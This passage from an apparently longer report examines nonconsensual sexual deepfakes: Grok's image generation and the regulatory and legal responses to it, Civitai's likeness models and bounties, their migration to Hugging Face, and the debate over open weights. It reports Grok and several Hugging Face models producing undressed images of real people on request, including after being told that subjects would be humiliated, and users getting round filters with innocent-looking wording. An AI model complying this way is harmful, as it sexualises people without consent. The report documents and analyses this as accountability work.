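Some of the fixes worked. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53 percent to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. The restriction to paying users must have helped reduce the volume, since verified accounts had made only 22 percent of the images before it. It also tied each request to a payment, much as ElevenLabs did after people misused its voice cloning in 2023. But a paywall doesn't limit what kinds of images paying users can make, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

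The wider block of 14 January seems to have worked less well than xAI described. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private. Reuters then had nine reporters ask Grok to alter photographs in ways that the subjects supposedly had not agreed to. According to Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the test, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. Reuters reported that xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when asked about the results.

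In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the baseline, and xAI gave no figures for its app and website. In response to the Commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI reported further steps, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. It also ended free image generation in the Imagine tab of its app and website.

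The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying a suspension was not warranted, but agreed to independent annual audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner concluded in the June findings that the complaint was well-founded and still unresolved, because the companies had not demonstrated that the new safeguards worked.

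### Whether the user or the developer is responsible

X Corp. and xAI disagreed with the findings. They told the Commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the user decides whether to use somebody's photograph. They also argued that the law did not require them to obtain consent, because people make such pictures for personal and artistic purposes. Musk had made a similar argument on 3 January, when he said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

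Someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate has chosen the victim and usually knows that she would object, so the user is at fault, but that doesn't clear the company. The Commissioner answered that X Corp. and xAI collected the photographs and prompts and processed them with a tool they had built, hosted and offered as a business. They therefore needed the consent of the people depicted, and they had no process for getting it.

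Whatever its merits for software on a private computer, Stability AI's comparison of image models to paintbrushes doesn't fit Grok. A paintbrush maker never sees the painting, whereas xAI's servers received each request and made each picture, and in the case of @Grok, xAI's account then published it. xAI told the Commissioner that @Grok was in many ways "like any other user account on X". This seems to weaken its case, because xAI operates that account and the companies themselves argue that account holders are responsible for what they post.

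The companies also say in their defence that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough in its sample from the same weeks. Some users probably did disguise their requests, but many did not need to. Disguised requests are also foreseeable, which is why OpenAI tests its filters with hostile prompts before a release.

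The Commissioner conceded that verifying the consent of everyone in a photograph may be impractical on a service as general as X, but still concluded that the companies needed consent and had to prevent sexualised deepfakes by other means. This is a reasonable way to handle group photos and other innocent edits, since a service that reliably blocks sexualised images of real people has much less need to verify consent.

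xAI has chosen a rule that is harder to enforce than a general ban on nudity. On 14 January Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow topless images of imaginary adults but not of real ones. The software then has to work out whether a face belongs to a real person, which OpenAI's Sora failed to do with Bryan Cranston.

### Lawsuits and investigations

In the United States, 35 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI in January. They asked it to remove the images, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their pictures, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The City of Baltimore filed its *Complaint* (2026) against the companies in March under the city's consumer protection ordinance.

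Virginia and Oregon, which had both joined the letter, filed separate suits on 23 November, the first by any state, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). No court has yet ruled on their allegations. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026).

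Both states rely on consumer protection law and mainly claim that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok was. This largely avoids the dispute over who made each picture, because the companies themselves made the promises about safety. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), the maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total would depend on what the courts count as one violation. On the day of the filings, X's safety team responded that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards and that it had since tightened them.

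Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and has made no findings about Grok. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that the Online Safety Act limits the investigation to X and excludes xAI.

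The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X has published three annual reports under this rule, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. In July the Commission accepted corrective measures from X in a separate case, which had led to a €120 million fine in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

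The European investigation may have a gap similar to Ofcom's. In January AI Forensics warned that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, where the group had found far more explicit images than on X.

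## Models of real people on Civitai and the dispute over open release

xAI tightened the rules for Grok's users, but no company can do the same for people who run Stable Diffusion or Flux at home. The websites where these people find add-ons are the closest thing to a gatekeeper, and until May 2025 Civitai was the main place to find models of real people.

### How Civitai rewarded likeness models

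Civitai, a company in Boise, Idaho, opened its site in late 2022 for people who modify open-weight image models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes the site's main novelty as an easy web interface, with large sample pictures beside each download and the ratings, likes and comments of a social network. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users. Most of its files are LoRAs and other small add-ons.

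Users can pay each other in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per thousand. They could tip the maker of a likeness model, and a leaderboard ranked "celebrity" creators. From autumn 2023 they could also post a bounty, a public request with a Buzz reward for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported soon afterwards that most bounties for models of real people were for celebrities and influencers, almost all women, but at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online.

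Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from the first 14 months or so. Of these, 323 asked for a real person, including 289 for a woman and 31 for a man. Only 24 were openly sexual in their wording or example pictures, but those are weak evidence of how people used the results. About 86 percent of the requests for real people involved LoRAs, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. A LoRA is worse for the person depicted than a single picture because anyone who has the file can keep making new pictures of them.

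In three bounties, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, the requester said the woman in the pictures was his wife, but only after other users objected. Civitai gave the supposed subjects no way to confirm these claims.

The payments were small. Bounties paid $5 to $6 on average, and Hawkins and colleagues put the tips for all likeness models at about $1,500, or about 4 cents for each of the 34,439 models they counted. Attention was probably the bigger reward, since the average likeness model had more than 400 downloads. Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one model, but a few shared a great many, including one user who uploaded 975.

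### Counting the models

Hawkins and colleagues got the figure of 34,439 by searching Civitai for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024, and 80 percent of the models were LoRAs. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, instead used a "person of interest" flag in the site's data and found 33,804 likeness models among 221,304 add-ons, or about 15 percent. The close match between the two counts is reassuring, though they aren't independent because they cover the same site at nearly the same time.

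Some of the subjects were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues also checked by hand 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. These likeness models made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the Flux variants. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs in the study were likeness models.

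The study does not show how many deepfakes were made with these models. Hawkins and colleagues read the models' names, tags and descriptions but, for ethical reasons, generated no images. A downloaded model might never be used, or it might produce thousands of pictures. The tags are also a poor guide to purpose. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but uploaders had good reason to avoid "nude" because Civitai's rules banned openly sexual content about real people. Models that people made at home and never shared, or shared only in private groups, don't appear in either count.

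### The gap in the old rules

Civitai's rules prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but they applied to what visitors could see on the site, such as the sample pictures. A model of an actress was acceptable if its samples showed her fully dressed, even if its maker had trained it on nude images and said so in the description, as one did. Anyone who downloaded the file could then use it to make whatever images they liked.

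Civitai chose which models to police, and its handling of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows that a host can enforce a rule about models reasonably well when it wants to. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the researchers found no models meant to produce photorealistic minors.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Its site put a notice on some of these bounties, saying that only work-safe images were allowed and that the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests for real people and on only 58 percent of the sexual ones, where it mattered more. (With 24 sexual requests, that second figure rests on very few cases.)

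### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

In spring 2025, pressure from card payment companies led Civitai to make changes that two years of critical reporting had not brought about. It banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money on likenesses of real people, and made such content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These measures were not enough, and on 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

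Civitai lost its card payments anyway, because its existing processor suspended service around the same time. The ban was one of the steps Civitai had to take to find a replacement.

Tensor.Art, a rival site, soon came under the same pressure and "temporarily" restricted both pornographic material and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can act fast, and a business that depends on cards can hardly refuse them. But they are accountable to no one for where they draw the line, and in these cases they drew it broadly. Tensor.Art's restriction included pornography that depicts no real person, and Civitai's applies even to people who want to share models of their own faces.

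Civitai's ban was still in place in early 2026, but the site had not fully enforced it. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in January that bounties for both sexual and non-sexual deepfakes were still on the site.

### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files before deleting them. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. By July 2025, they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

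Five thousand models is about 15 percent of the number on Civitai at the start of the year. So most of the models did not reappear on the most obvious alternative site, at least at first, and casual users presumably found them harder to get. Wagner and Cetinic stress, however, that no ban can reach copies on people's own computers, and that 14.9 million downloads had already taken place.

Hugging Face's rules were stricter than Civitai's old ones. They forbid content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all likeness models, but the company did not enforce them vigorously. Transformer sent it a list of models, including one made to produce sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some of the models, left others,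 and did not ban the users who had uploaded the most. Its spokesperson invited people to report any such content they found.

A year later, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for AI Forensics, examined Spaces, which are small user-built apps on Hugging Face that anyone can use in a web browser. The researchers used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent checked their outputs for forbidden content, and none checked prompts or uploaded photos. The researchers then gave nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces the same plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

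To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests:

- 73 percent were sexual.
- Of the sexual requests, 83 percent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 percent of those people were women.
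- 6.7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved someone recognisable.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because they didn't record accounts, and a user who reworded the same request ten times after error messages would count ten times. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Likeness models on Civitai mostly depicted famous women, partly because making one takes about 20 photographs. An editing model, by contrast, needs one photograph and no training, so it works just as well on people who aren't famous.

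These tools use open weights, but they run on Hugging Face's computers, so the company is much better placed to prevent misuse than Stability AI was when people ran its model at home. Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026 to ask what it was doing about the problem. She noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

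That may be partly right, because each Space runs its author's own code and handles requests in its own way. But Hugging Face could test the apps instead of watching every request. In a 5 August update to its project web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests Spaces automatically and had already found some that could produce NCII.

### The case for open weights and the replies to it

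Supporters of open release have better arguments than Emad Mostaque's 2022 claim that fakes were coming anyway, including the value of open weights for research. Wagner and Cetinic needed the weights to run the ten most popular complete models on Civitai with identical settings and the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women in the resulting images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Ghosh and colleagues used OpenAI's models to sort bounties, but the models refused to examine the most explicit pictures. They suggest that later studies consider models running on researchers' own machines. Critics reply that a developer can give weights only to researchers, as Stable Diffusion's makers did at first. However, the developer would then choose who examines its model.

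Artists want open weights because they can train a model on their own style or characters. The same technique produces models of real people, and no one has found a way to allow the first use and prevent the second in a model that other people can retrain. Running a model at home also lets people edit family photographs without sending them to a company, but it means that no one observes a user who makes a fake nude of a colleague.

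The broadest argument for open release is competition. If only a few companies have good models, their staff decide what images everyone may generate, and they can change the rules, as OpenAI did for public figures in 2025. That is a real drawback of closed models, but it seems a weak reason to accept sexual images of people who did not consent to them.

Opponents of open release mainly argue that it is permanent. Supporters can answer that most people use whatever is easiest to find, so a ban at a large site does a lot of good even if the files survive elsewhere. Only a small share of Civitai's models reappeared on Hugging Face, which gives this some support. Opponents also object that filters don't bind people who run a model at home. Supporters can answer that hosted services fail too, since Grok made well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks without users needing its weights.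 But xAI reduced the output within days once it chose to act, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

### Judging a release by what it adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose settling such disputes by assessing marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with other tools, such as Photoshop or a closed model. In their framework, an analyst should name the threat, establish how much of it existed before open models and how well existing defences worked, and then look for evidence of what open models add and how hard that addition is to defend against. The analyst should also state any assumptions openly.

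Comparing the risks of open models with those of older tools often helps supporters of open release, because many alleged dangers have not been assessed this way. But when Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they concluded that open models add considerable risk and that good defences are hard to find.

The Civitai figures mostly support the same conclusion. Sexual deepfakes existed before, and Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2019 report that 96 percent of the deepfakes then online were pornographic. But there was no public library of tens of thousands of reusable likenesses, free to download and usable by people with no skill in editing pictures. The hosted services of the time were no substitute, because OpenAI and Midjourney don't let users attach a LoRA made by someone else.

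It is harder to tell whether each new release adds much harm. Uploads of likeness models rose sharply after Flux came out in August 2024, although anyone could already have made such models with Stable Diffusion. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better pictures and easier customisation drove the increase. Some of the new files may have been replacements for existing ones, because a LoRA made for one base model generally doesn't work with another. A second model of the same person adds less harm than a first model of someone new, but neither study counts the two separately.

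The added-risk argument also depends on the baseline. If developers compare each new model with all earlier open models, every release can seem to add little risk, even though the releases together take people from editing photos in Photoshop to making fake nudes with one click. A developer who uses this argument should therefore compare a new model with a world without open image models, as well as with the open models already available.

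The figures don't measure the amount of harm. That would require knowing how many people were depicted in sexual images made with these models, and how many of those images would have existed without them.

### What can still be done

Filtering sexual images out of the training data is still worthwhile, even though fine-tuning can undo it. It does little to stop a determined hobbyist, but the people who sent requests to the AI Forensics Spaces were using a finished tool in a browser, and many of them would probably have stopped if it had produced nothing useful.

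Licences can help in the same limited way. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would be removed from the site's own image generator. Civitai, a visible business, complied within days, but people who already had the weights could still use them to make explicit images.

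Hosting sites have the most room to improve, and they can do so without anyone having to recall files already released. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that these sites require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person, and ban the small group of users who upload the most. Hosts could also test image-editing apps before listing them.

Most laws in this area concern images, and only a few reach the tools.

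| Law | Developer | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | Must remove reported images, but not models | Yes, for publishing or threatening to publish |
| EU directive on violence against women | No | Authorities can order it to remove images | Yes, for making an image and then publishing it |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Yes, if the system is meant for NCII or lacks reasonable safeguards | Unclear if it only stores files | Yes |
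| UK offences of creating or requesting intimate images | No | No | Yes, even if the image stays private |
| UK offences on CSAM generators (2025 bill) | Yes, for making or adapting one | Yes, for knowingly supplying one | Yes, for possessing one |

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, three days before Civitai announced its ban. The act makes knowingly publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This procedure covers images but not LoRAs, so a woman who finds a model of herself online can't use it to have the model taken down.

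The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to make publishing such images a crime and to ensure that they come down promptly, including by letting authorities issue binding removal orders to hosts. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. The newer ban goes further. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it forbids AI systems designed to make NCII or CSAM, as well as those without reasonable safeguards against it, and that it applies to developers and to users who create such images. The European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026, and it is due to start on 2 December if the Council of the EU formally adopts it.

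Stan (2026) argued in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. This seems only partly right, because a Space that undresses people on request is a working AI system with no safeguards, which is what the ban describes, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices. A LoRA on its own is more doubtful, because it does nothing until somebody combines it with a base model.

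In the United Kingdom, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The 2026 offence would cover a bounty for a nude picture but probably not a bounty for a model with non-sexual sample images, which is what most of Civitai's bounties for real people requested. The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator. As of July 2026, the government also planned to ban "nudify" apps by the end of the year.

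Punishing only publication may push people to make deepfakes in private more than it deters them from making them. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users learning to produce images in private as the penalties for sharing grow. The British offence of creating such images applies to them too, but the police would first have to learn that the images exist.
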